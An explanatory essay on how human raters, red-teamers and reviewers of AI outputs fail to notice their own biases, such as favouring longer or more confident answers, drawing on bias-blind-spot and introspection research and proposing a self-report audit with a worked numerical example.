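# Human overseers' blindness to their own biases when evaluating AI outputs

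## The bias blind spot and the people who judge AI outputs

AI developers depend on people to judge their systems' outputs. Some compare answers so that a model can learn which kind to give, others try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and others check individual outputs before anyone acts on them. Features that have little to do with quality, such as an answer's length or how confident it sounds, can sway all of these people. Psychologists have found that people readily suspect such influences in others but are poor at detecting them in themselves, an asymmetry known as the bias blind spot.

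Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about tax law, one forty words long and the other two hundred. The rater picks the longer one and sincerely gives accuracy as the reason. It may be more accurate, but the extra length may also have made it look better researched than it was. The rater would probably give the same reason in either case.

There is good evidence that length can have this effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. For the same question, some readers saw a long explanation, some saw a short one, and the rest saw only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect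 answer, readers of long explanations put more confidence in the correct one about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers who saw no explanation and 50% for guessing.

Records of real comparisons suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined pairs from MultiPref, a collection of human judgements, in which one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other. Excluding ties, the longer response won 73% of them. The longer answers may often have been better, so this does not prove bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) is more worrying. It found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were again generally longer, but tended to score worse on safety-critical qualities.

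### Raters, red-teamers and reviewers

An overseer here means anyone whose judgement of an AI output helps to train, test or approve the system. Depending on their job, overseers' mistakes affect the system's training, its test results or the decision to approve it.

A rater scores outputs or picks the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the rater sees two responses to one prompt and marks a point on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The result is a preference label, which records that this person judged one response better than the other. Some early projects let raters mark eight degrees of preference but kept only the winner for training. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, since the winner only has to be preferred to the other.

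Raters can be experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 such comparisons from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks, along with 1,539 sets of scores against a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance. They describe preferences and rubric scores as the two main kinds of feedback for improving a model on work whose correctness cannot be checked automatically.

Preference labels matter mostly because developers use them to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects many labels and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a score, and it is trained to score preferred responses above rejected ones. The developer then has the language model write many new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts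 the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers have replaced some human labels with labels from AI systems, in proportions they do not publish. They also use human preferences to compare models.

A reward model learns from raters' labels and has no access to their motives. If raters prefer long answers while believing they are rewarding accuracy, the model also learns to reward length. Lambert lists wordiness among the habits that pass from preference data into finished models, and adds that it is easier to detect and correct than most.

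A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. Each reported failure includes what the red-teamer typed, what the model did, and the red-teamer's judgment that this counts as a failure. Developers use these findings to decide whether to release a model and how to restrict it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model and its tests, Anthropic wrote that its findings would inform the release of later models and the safeguards around them. Red-teamers are susceptible to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes and giving it extra weight. Someone convinced that a model handles medical questions safely may stop after three medical prompts.

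A reviewer checks one output or decision before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads an AI-drafted referral letter or a programmer approves a change that an AI agent has written. The reviewer accepts, amends or rejects it, and a bad decision first harms whoever relies on that output. The familiar danger here is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output too readily and neglecting evidence against it.

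### The studies of 2002

The bias blind spot got its name from *The Bias Blind Spot*, a paper by three psychologists then at Stanford (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). In one of the three surveys that open the paper, 24 students in a psychology class read short descriptions of eight biases, including the tendency to take credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and the tendency to think attractive people more capable than they are. The descriptions avoided the word "bias" and used "effect" or "tendency" instead. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, and rated themselves lower on all eight.

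Students at a selective university might reasonably think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers gave the survey to 30 students in the next year's class and asked them to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap narrowed but remained, at 5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates, and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases individually. It also appeared among 76 travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport, who rated themselves directly against the other travellers there that day.

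People did not claim to be better at everything. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job will take, though the difference could have been due to chance. The travellers rated themselves the same as everyone else on these traits. People seem to claim superiority for faults they do not notice themselves committing.

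None of these surveys checked whether anyone was biased, so a particular respondent may have been right to claim less bias than other people. The two remaining studies tried to address this by getting people to display a bias and then asking them about it.

In the first of these, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against other Stanford students on three good traits (dependability, objectivity, consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness, selfishness). Of the 91, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves better than average in this way. Finally, the researchers asked them how their self-ratings would compare with the most accurate and objective measures available.

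The study made it easy for the students to admit bias. They had just shown the tendency, the text described it as normal, and the researchers had said they wanted accuracy. Yet only 24% of the 79 students said that objective measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

Some of the students must have been right. Pronin and her co-authors allowed for this by supposing that about half of the 91, or 46 students, were better than average. Sixty students had stood by their flattering ratings or asked for better ones, so on that assumption at least 14 of them were wrong. We can't tell from this which students were wrong. The calculation also depends on "average" meaning the median, since more than half of a group can be above its mean.

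For the last study, the researchers gave 20 pairs of strangers a made-up test of "social intelligence". Whatever the answers, they told one member of each pair that he or she had scored 14 out of 18, and the other 6 out of 18. Both then rated how valid the test was. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the supposed high scorer rated it more valid than the low scorer did. The average ratings were 4.53 for high scorers and 2.13 for low scorers on a seven-point scale. Participants then read about the tendency to approve of tests one does well on, saw their own and their partner's scores and ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test.

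In those 15 pairs, people saw more influence on their partner (4.30) than on themselves (3.57), but the result is weaker than these averages suggest. When the researchers asked whether the ratings reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the asymmetry came from high scorers judging low scorers' complaints. Each partner had also received the opposite score, so nobody judged a person who had reached the same opinion for the same reason. Some of the apparent blindness to one's own bias could therefore be a general readiness to see bias in people who disagree.

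Still, the basic pattern has held up. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the 2002 findings in preregistered experiments in 2021. It also describes work by West and colleagues, who found the same asymmetry for reasoning errors such as ignoring how common something is when estimating its probability. But the participants in 2002 were judging themselves and a bogus test, so applying the findings to someone comparing two chatbot answers requires a further inference.

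### Measuring the blind spot

The usual measure follows the design of the early surveys. A respondent reads a list of biases and gives two ratings for each: how susceptible the average person is, and how susceptible the respondent is. If $A_i$ is the rating of the average person on item $i$, $S_i$ is the respondent's rating of himself or herself, and there are $n$ items, then

$$\text{blind spot score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - S_i).$$

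A positive score means the respondent claims to be less biased than average. The following invented example uses three tendencies that matter in rating AI answers and a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tendency | Average rater | Self | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the longer answer | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting confident wording | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Favouring the answer shown first | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The differences add up to 3, and dividing by the three items gives a score of 1. The score hides this rater's admission of being worse than others about order. A rater who answered 7 for others and 6 for self on every item would also score 1, despite admitting to a great deal of bias.

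In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a standard 14-item scale on which people compare their own bias with the average American's, and gave it to 661 people in the United States. The mean score was 1.48, and the maximum is 6. By a fairly lenient statistical test, 85.2% scored above zero, meaning they rated themselves as less biased than the average American, and only one person scored reliably below zero. Most people cannot be less biased than their peers, so many of the respondents must be mistaken, but the scores don't show which ones, and an individual rater with a score of 2 may be right.

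### Four things to keep apart

The conclusion that raters are biased and do not know it contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The example of the rater with the two answers about tax law can help separate them.

A rater is biased by length if the length of an output systematically affects their judgement more than it should. Researchers can test for this by varying length while holding quality steady and comparing the results over many judgements, without relying on raters' opinions of their own fairness.

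The bias blind spot is a belief about oneself relative to other people, so a researcher can measure it with a questionnaire, without using any AI output. It is a poor way to identify biased raters because, as Scopelliti and colleagues note, earlier tests had found little or no relation between a person's blind spot for a given bias and how strongly that person shows the bias.

A third possibility is that length affected the rater's choice, but the rater didn't report the effect or understated it. Showing this kind of unnoticed influence requires measuring both the effect on the judgement and the rater's own account of it. Steyvers and colleagues measured how length affected confidence but did not ask readers whether length had swayed them, so their result is evidence of bias but doesn't show whether readers noticed it. A rater who writes "I went for the fuller answer" has noticed the influence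 but may still be biased.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises the classic demonstration, a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. Even this is evidence of position bias only across the group, since any one shopper who chose the rightmost pair might have chosen it in any position.

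Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has secretly replaced one's choice with the option one rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph before asking people to explain their choice. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. After many of the swaps they missed, they justified their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected. Wu ran a similar test with 50 people rating AI answers, and they missed 91% of the swaps. But the page asking for a justification showed only the substituted answer, without the original for comparison.

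These results do not show that anything improper influenced the original choice. The rater might have picked the longer tax answer because it was more accurate, and then failed to notice when it was swapped for the shorter one. Another rater might catch every swap and still have chosen by length each time.

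## Why people miss their own biases, and whether expertise protects them

To judge whether an answer's length swayed them, raters usually think back over the decision. If they remember checking facts and don't remember caring about length, they conclude that length played no part. Much of the psychology of the bias blind spot is about why this seemingly sensible check fails.

### Where reported reasons come from

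*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, they work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that.

The best-known example of people missing their own biases is an experiment in which shoppers chose among identical stockings. The stockings' position influenced their choices, but when interviewers asked directly about this, virtually all of the shoppers denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had found the effect by accident, while trying without success to manipulate the stockings' smell.

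In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

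When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. To see whether this was real insight, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a ratio for each target word:

$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{cued students who gave the word} - \text{uncued students who gave it}}.$$

The ratio's denominator estimates how many students the cue influenced. Suppose 12 students give a word after seeing the cue, and 6 students in an equally large group give it without the cue. The cue then accounts for about 6 answers, and if 3 students report an influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words no students reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the cue had probably influenced. Even a ratio of 100% would not prove that students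 could tell what had influenced them, because those who reported an influence might not be the ones who had felt it.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had established was useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

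Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from the results how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. Critics objected that the two never defined the processes people supposedly couldn't access, and faulted some of the statistics. A reanalysis of one related experiment found clear evidence that participants did have some access. The work still supports the narrower conclusion that a sincere and detailed reason may not be the real one.

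### Looking inward at oneself and outward at others

This explains how an influence can go unnoticed, but not why people see more bias in others than in themselves. If everyone relies on the same ideas about what causes what, those ideas should mislead them equally about themselves and others. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues proposed that people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for a motive or a feeling of being swayed. Most biases produce neither, and people take their absence as a sign that they were fair. Pronin calls this misplaced trust in looking inward the introspection illusion.

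A rater might choose the longer answer in 18 of 20 comparisons, remember thinking only about accuracy, and see no cause for concern. A colleague who saw the same choices might suspect a preference for length. The rater could look at the record too, but would be less inclined to treat it as evidence.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested this idea in several experiments, which Pronin later described in a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (Zanna, 2009). One experiment reused the bogus social intelligence test from the 2002 studies, but this time the researchers told all the test-takers that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and judged whether their score had biased that rating. Each observer saw one person's marked test and validity rating, and half of the observers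 also heard a recording of that person's thoughts. The test-taker and observer were judging the same opinion, unlike the partners in the 2002 studies.

The test-takers again saw less bias in themselves than observers saw in them. Observers suspected more bias when the test-taker had been harsher about the test (a correlation of 0.48), but test-takers' suspicions of themselves were only weakly related to their harshness (0.17). The pattern was similar when people rated their own traits against the average, with correlations of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people rating themselves.

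Hearing the recordings did not change how much bias the observers saw. The observers did not seem to think that the test-takers were hiding anything, since most people in separate groups judged the recorded thoughts to be genuine. So the asymmetry arises partly because people give other people's thoughts less weight than their own, and not only because they can't hear them. The recordings also contained little sign of bias, as only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased.

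With only 27 test-takers, the correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test-takers may have paid more attention to their own behaviour than the figure suggests.

In another of the experiments, students chose what bias would mean in various situations. In one, a roulette wheel had landed on red four times in a row, and the students could define bias as a thought (black must be due) or an action (placing an unusually large bet on black). When the gambler was "you", 68% chose the thought, compared with 42% when the gambler was "Linda".

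A later experiment in Pronin's chapter changed what people would find when they looked inward. Students at a selective American university read about a proposal to mark down applicants from the Northeast. The materials were on purple paper, and the researchers told some students that the colour had been irritating people. Northeasterners who were told this rated themselves as less biased than Northeasterners who were not. Both groups had the same stake in the policy, so they seem to have treated their irritation as a sign of bias unless they could blame it on the paper. The difference was only just statistically significant.

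*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, a 2022 paper by David Mandel and colleagues, gave the theory a harder test. The researchers asked 404 adults how prone they and the average respondent were to six biases, with other tasks in between. For each rating, people also reported how much they had tried to "get inside" the relevant person's head and how much they had considered how people generally behave. Pronin and Kugler had found that people reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others.

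Mandel and colleagues did not find this reversal. People reported relying more on general behaviour when judging both themselves (4.67 to 4.38 on a seven-point scale) and others (4.80 to 4.35). The gap was slightly smaller for themselves, which is in the direction the theory predicts. But differences in strategy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's blind spots, and had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

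These results count against the idea that the introspection illusion is the main cause of the blind spot, but the test has two weaknesses. It relied on people's reports of how they had reached a judgement, a kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson give reason to doubt. It also asked whether people had considered behaviour in general, when the theory is about whether they ignore their own behaviour. The experiments with test-takers and purple paper avoid at least the first problem. They are good evidence that the illusion exists, but they don't show how much of the blind spot it explains.

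### Naive realism and self-enhancement

A second proposed cause is naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are. People who hold it tend to think that anyone who disagrees with them is badly informed or biased. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace the blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgements sometimes differ from our own. A rater who finds answer A clearer may treat its clarity as a fact and conclude, without any introspection, that a colleague who prefers B was swayed by its confident tone.

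Self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself, is a simpler explanation. Bias sounds like a fault, so people deny having it. Scopelliti and colleagues tried to separate this motive from naive realism by asking 156 people to compare their abilities with other people's. If self-enhancement alone caused the blind spot, people with large blind spots should rate themselves highly at everything. Instead, they rated themselves higher than other participants did at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but lower at hard ones, such as juggling. They seemed to consider how well they could do the task and forget that most people find using a mouse easy and juggling hard.

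That fits naive realism better than flattery, though the correlations were small (0.13 for easy tasks and −0.14 for hard ones). A habit of choosing extreme points on rating scales could also produce all of these results, because it would enlarge both the blind spot score and the ratings of ability.

Other results suggest that self-enhancement plays some part. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots had slightly higher self-esteem and were more inclined to claim familiarity with things that don't exist, such as "plates of parallax". They found no relation between the blind spot and narcissism or a general sense of superiority.

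In the 2002 surveys, people rated themselves no better than others on faults they could easily notice, such as procrastination, which seemed to count against self-enhancement. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the comparison with one small sample of students in Hong Kong and two much larger samples of American adults. Across the three samples, people rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, and as less prone to the ordinary faults by about a third of a standard deviation. The original surveys were probably too small to detect the second difference.

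People claim to be less prone than others even to faults they can feel, such as procrastination, which weakens one piece of evidence for the introspection illusion. They claim a larger advantage for biases. This could be because biases work through processes people can't observe in themselves, but people may also dislike admitting to bias more than to procrastination.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also found that, in both American samples, people who believed more strongly in their own free will had somewhat larger blind spots, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.22. Belief in free will in general was much more weakly related to blind spot size. Perhaps people who feel in control of their choices find it harder to imagine something influencing them unnoticed. But the researchers did not try to change anyone's belief, so they can't tell whether it causes the blind spot. Belief in one's own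 free will also accounts for no more than about 5% of the variation in blind spot size.

### How the questions are asked

In the typical survey, respondents learn that psychologists have found a bias in people, then rate themselves and the average person on it. Mandel and colleagues suggest that much of the blind spot may come from this opening statement. Respondents have no reason to doubt it, so they say that the average person is biased. But they have learned nothing specific about themselves, so they can rate themselves using whatever they already know.

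If this is right, people should agree more closely about others than about themselves, and more of their ratings of others should fall above the middle of the scale. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns in two experiments with a total of 1,057 people. In the first, 74.4% of respondents rated other people above the midpoint on average, while 49.6% rated themselves above it. They concluded that this explanation had more support than the introspection illusion or the idea that people with large blind spots are in fact less biased.

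Their evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Rating others above the midpoint more often than oneself is nearly the same as having a blind spot, so almost any explanation predicts it. The wider spread of self-ratings is more informative, but it could also reflect real differences between people, since respondents know how they themselves differ but not how others do. A more direct test would vary the opening statement, telling some respondents that the tendency is common and only describing it to others.

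One of the original 2002 surveys gives the theory some independent support. Respondents rated themselves, one of their parents, and the average American. They rated their parent as less biased than the average American and, in most cases, no more biased than themselves. Introspection can't easily explain this, since people can't observe a parent's thoughts. Knowing somebody well may be enough to stop people applying a general statement to them, though affection for a parent could have the same effect.

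But survey wording can't explain the whole blind spot. Pronin and Kugler's observers saw more bias in a particular judgement than the test-takers did, when both had that judgement in front of them. Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated the 2002 question about objective measures, and only 18% of the larger American sample admitted that they had rated themselves too favourably. Survey scores probably exaggerate the blind spot, but people do seem to judge themselves differently from others. The proposed causes could all be at work together, and nobody has yet shown how much each contributes.

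### Whether intelligence helps

People's scores on the blind spot scale are quite stable, which suggests that the blind spot is not merely confusion about the questions. Scopelliti and colleagues gave their 14-item scale to 172 people and invited them to retake it eight days later. Among the 83 who did, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80. People who claimed to be unusually free of one bias also tended to claim the same for the others. The scale's internal consistency was 0.86, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.70. Stable scores do not prove that the respondents were deluded, since people who really are less biased would also give stable answers.

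The evidence doesn't show that cleverer people have smaller blind spots, although studies disagree about the direction of the relation. One might expect smaller blind spots if cleverer people know their own minds better or understand that biases affect everyone.

| Study | Measure of ability | People | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Verbal SAT score, as people recalled it | 248 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
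| Scopelliti and colleagues | Maths SAT score, as people recalled it | 248 | −0.13 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Questions with tempting wrong answers | 101 | −0.23 |
| Mandel and colleagues, experiment 1 | Eight-item reasoning test | 653 | 0.20 |
| Mandel and colleagues, experiment 2 | Ten-item reasoning test | 404 | 0.20 |

The SAT is an American university entrance exam. A positive correlation means that more able people tended to claim a greater advantage over others in being less biased. West, Meserve and Stanovich had also found in 2012 that people with a larger blind spot scored higher on several measures of ability and thinking style.

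The choice of biases doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. West and colleagues asked about reasoning errors and Scopelliti and colleagues mostly about social biases, but the first of Mandel and colleagues' experiments used Scopelliti's items and still found a positive correlation. Recalled exam scores may explain part of the disagreement, because fewer than half of those asked supplied their scores and some may have misremembered them. All of the correlations are small, and none gives much reason to expect intelligence to remove the blind spot.

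To check whether more able people claim to be less biased because they really are, Mandel and colleagues tested people for six biases as well as asking about them. People who did better on the reasoning test were less prone to three of them: letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate, judging a decision by how it turned out, and accepting an argument because its conclusion sounded right. They showed no detectable advantage on the other three, which included the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality affect one's opinion of everything else.

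People with a larger blind spot for a bias, meaning they claimed to be less prone to it than others, showed less of that bias only for the halo effect. They were not detectably less prone to the other five biases. Earlier tests, including a 2012 study by West and his co-authors, had found little or no such relation.

The blind spot may also affect how people respond to one another. Scopelliti and colleagues had 178 people estimate the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate, they showed the person a guess that supposedly came from another participant, and offered a chance to revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

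$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

If someone first guesses 10 kilograms, sees a guess of 20 and changes to 12, the weight on advice is 0.2. People with fairly small blind spots (one standard deviation below the mean) averaged 0.223, and those with fairly large ones (one standard deviation above) averaged 0.164, about a quarter less. Both groups mostly kept to their own estimates. The analysis didn't measure whether the advice made people more accurate, so it doesn't show whether their reluctance to take it made their estimates worse. In the same paper, people with larger blind spots also benefited less from brief training on another bias.

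### Whether expertise helps

Professionals have more practice at judging than the students and online volunteers in most of these studies, and their mistakes matter more. Forensic examiners are a good comparison for people who review AI outputs, because they too assess evidence while possibly seeing information that should not influence them. Mandel and colleagues report that forensic experts regard bias as a problem among other experts but see much less of it in their own judgements, citing a global survey by Kukucka and colleagues in 2017 and a survey by Zappala and colleagues in 2018. Similarly, Chandrashekar and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly affected their colleagues' judgement but not their own.

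These surveys show that expertise doesn't remove the asymmetry, though many of the experts may be right about themselves. If one examiner in five were badly biased, the profession would have a serious problem, but the other four could truthfully say that they were not badly biased. Such claims become implausible as a group only when nearly every examiner makes them.

Expertise can still reduce bias. A tax lawyer comparing two answers about tax can check the claims, so has less need to rely on length or a confident tone. But less biased people are not necessarily better at noticing the bias that remains. The lawyer may be right to feel less vulnerable than a layperson and still be wrong about a particular case, especially one outside the lawyer's specialty.

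Experts may also be better at producing explanations. Some people who solved Maier's cord problem said the idea had just dawned on them, but one solver, a psychology professor, described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be wary of treating a fluent account of a decision as an accurate one.

Knowing about biases does not seem to be enough either. The Hong Kong students in Chandrashekar and colleagues' first study were taking a social psychology class and knew about common biases in judgement. They still rated themselves as less biased than other students at their university (5.60 against 6.35 on a nine-point scale). The study had only 45 students and no comparison group from outside the class, so the course may have narrowed the gap without closing it. Pronin and Kugler found that reading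 about the limits of introspection removed the gap, at least in people's ratings of themselves immediately afterwards.

### When introspection can be trusted

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and is something people would expect to matter. A rater who rejects an answer because it cites a repealed law will probably say so. The order of the answers fails the second condition, because most people don't see why it should affect quality.

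Some evidence suggests that people can detect a bias when it enters their conscious thoughts. Pronin's chapter describes an experiment in which Californian students considered policy proposals that researchers had randomly linked to the Democrats or the Republicans. The students listed their thoughts before saying how they would vote. Party labels strongly affected their positions, and the students generally underestimated this effect compared with observers. But students whose lists mentioned a party's position were more likely to admit that party loyalty had influenced them.

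The strongest evidence for introspection comes from more recent work by Adam Morris and colleagues on choices between options with several attributes, as when someone weighs the price of a flat against its size and location. They used a series of such choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and found that people's own reports of those weights were often fairly accurate. This is a fairer test than asking people about a trick or an accidental influence, and many of the judgements that raters make resemble these choices. A lawyer asked to balance accuracy, completeness and clarity may well be able to say which counted most.

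But an accurate report of these weights can still miss a bias in how the rater perceived the attributes. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, described in Pronin's chapter, students watched an interview with a college instructor who had a foreign accent. Those who saw him act warmly found his accent more pleasant than those who saw him act coldly. The students were unaware of this, and even claimed that the accent had affected how much they liked him. Length could similarly make an answer seem more accurate to a rater. The rater would then be right to say that accuracy decided the choice, but would not know that the answer seemed more accurate partly because of its length.

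## Testing whether raters know what drives their choices

Raters can't tell by introspection alone whether an answer's length made it seem more accurate, but a self-report audit can help find out. A researcher measures how much length changed raters' choices, asks the raters how much they think it did, and compares the two.

### How to run a self-report audit

The researcher begins by making pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content. For example, an editor might lengthen a forty-word answer about tax law by restating its points. Other people check that neither version contains a fact, caveat or example that the other lacks. Asking a language model for a longer answer is quicker but riskier, because the model may add useful details or new mistakes. The same method works for confident wording, bullet points or the rhetoric of a debate.

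Raters then choose between the two versions. The researcher randomises which version comes first and mixes these pairs with ordinary ones so that raters are less likely to guess the purpose of the test. If length has no effect, raters should choose the longer version about half the time.

After the last choice, the researcher asks the raters what decided their choices, and only then asks how often length made the difference for them and how often it did for the other raters. Half of the raters should answer about the others first, in case one answer affects the other. By the end, raters may have forgotten their early choices, but asking about length after every pair would tell them what to watch for.

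The longer version's win rate shows whether length swayed the raters as a group. Such an influence is a bias only if length should not have mattered. Repetition can make a difficult explanation easier to follow, so the researcher has to decide in advance what raters should reward, and tell them.

If length decided more choices than the raters report, the raters as a group have underestimated its influence. If a single rater truly tends to pick the longer version 62% of the time, the researcher would need that rater's choices on about 135 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the tendency.

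The difference between what raters say about themselves and what they say about other raters measures the bias blind spot for this one feature. Averaged over all raters, the two answers should roughly match, because the group is describing itself both times. If they don't, the raters are wrong about themselves, others or both, and only the win rate can help show which. This doesn't test for choice blindness, because nobody has tampered with the choices.

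### A worked example

Suppose 20 raters judge ten matched pairs each and pick the longer version in 124 of the 200 judgments, or 62%. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 69%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. Afterwards, the raters say on average that length mattered in 5% of their own choices and 20% of other raters' choices.

The 62% and the 5% are not directly comparable, because the longer version would have won half of the pairs by luck. Let $L$ be the share of choices that length decided in favour of the longer version, and $S$ the share it decided in favour of the shorter one. If the remaining choices split evenly, the longer version's win rate $w$ is

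$$w = L + \frac{1 - L - S}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad L - S = 2w - 1.$$

Here $L - S$ is 0.24. If nobody chose an answer for being short, length decided 24% of the choices, nearly five times what the raters reported. If some people did, the total is higher. For example, the win rate would also be 62% if length decided 32% of choices in favour of the longer version and 8% in favour of the shorter one.

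The interval for the win rate puts $L - S$ between about 10% and 38%, entirely above the reported 5%. But that interval is valid only if the 200 choices are independent, and they may not be, because each rater made ten of them. If choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The interval for the win rate then widens to about 53% to 71%, and the lower limit for $L - S$ falls to between 5% and 6%, barely above the reported 5%. Recruiting more raters would narrow the interval more than giving the same raters extra pairs.

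The wording of the question also matters. Length decided about 24% of the choices, but about half of those would have gone the same way by chance. So if the researcher asks how often raters would have chosen differently without the difference in length, the right answer is about 12%. Even assuming the choices are independent, the interval for that figure runs from about 5% to 19%, and the audit would no longer clearly show that the raters had underestimated the influence of length.

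When asked about each other, the raters guessed 20%, close to the estimated 24%, so they seem to know that length sways people but think they are exceptions. If they had guessed 25% for both themselves and others, they would have been just as biased but aware of their bias.

### What studies of AI ratings have measured

Most studies of people rating AI outputs have carried out only parts of this procedure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. Without telling the crowdworkers, they instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously and uncertainly. The crowdworkers marked which outputs contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the wording was assertive.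 They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

Besides changing the models' tone, the instructions tended to make the hesitant answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis excluded them. The researchers' own checks should correct for most of these differences, although they acknowledged that the checks were not strictly unbiased. They did not ask the crowdworkers whether tone had swayed them, and they doubted that asking raters to justify their scores would fully reveal their biases.

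Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, came closer to an audit, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factual accuracy and creativity, then wrote prompts and rated several models' responses to each one from 1 to 100. Across 1,396 people and 29,347 responses, length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. With the other features held constant, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, while one that was one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt scored 3.69 points higher.

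After each conversation, participants rated how much each of the seven qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings were closely related to how well they thought the response did on each quality (a standardised association of about 0.55), but only weakly related to how much longer it was than its rivals (0.05 or less). So people who said they had chosen a response for its accuracy usually did think it accurate. But participants also tended to find longer responses more factual and informative, so length may have contributed to that impression. The longer responses may really have contained more facts, and nobody manipulated the length, so this does not prove bias.

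The participants did have some insight into how they treated length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight when rating other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. The relative importance participants gave the seven general priorities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave length. People may therefore know more about their taste for long answers than their stated priorities suggest, which is a good reason for an audit to ask about length directly.

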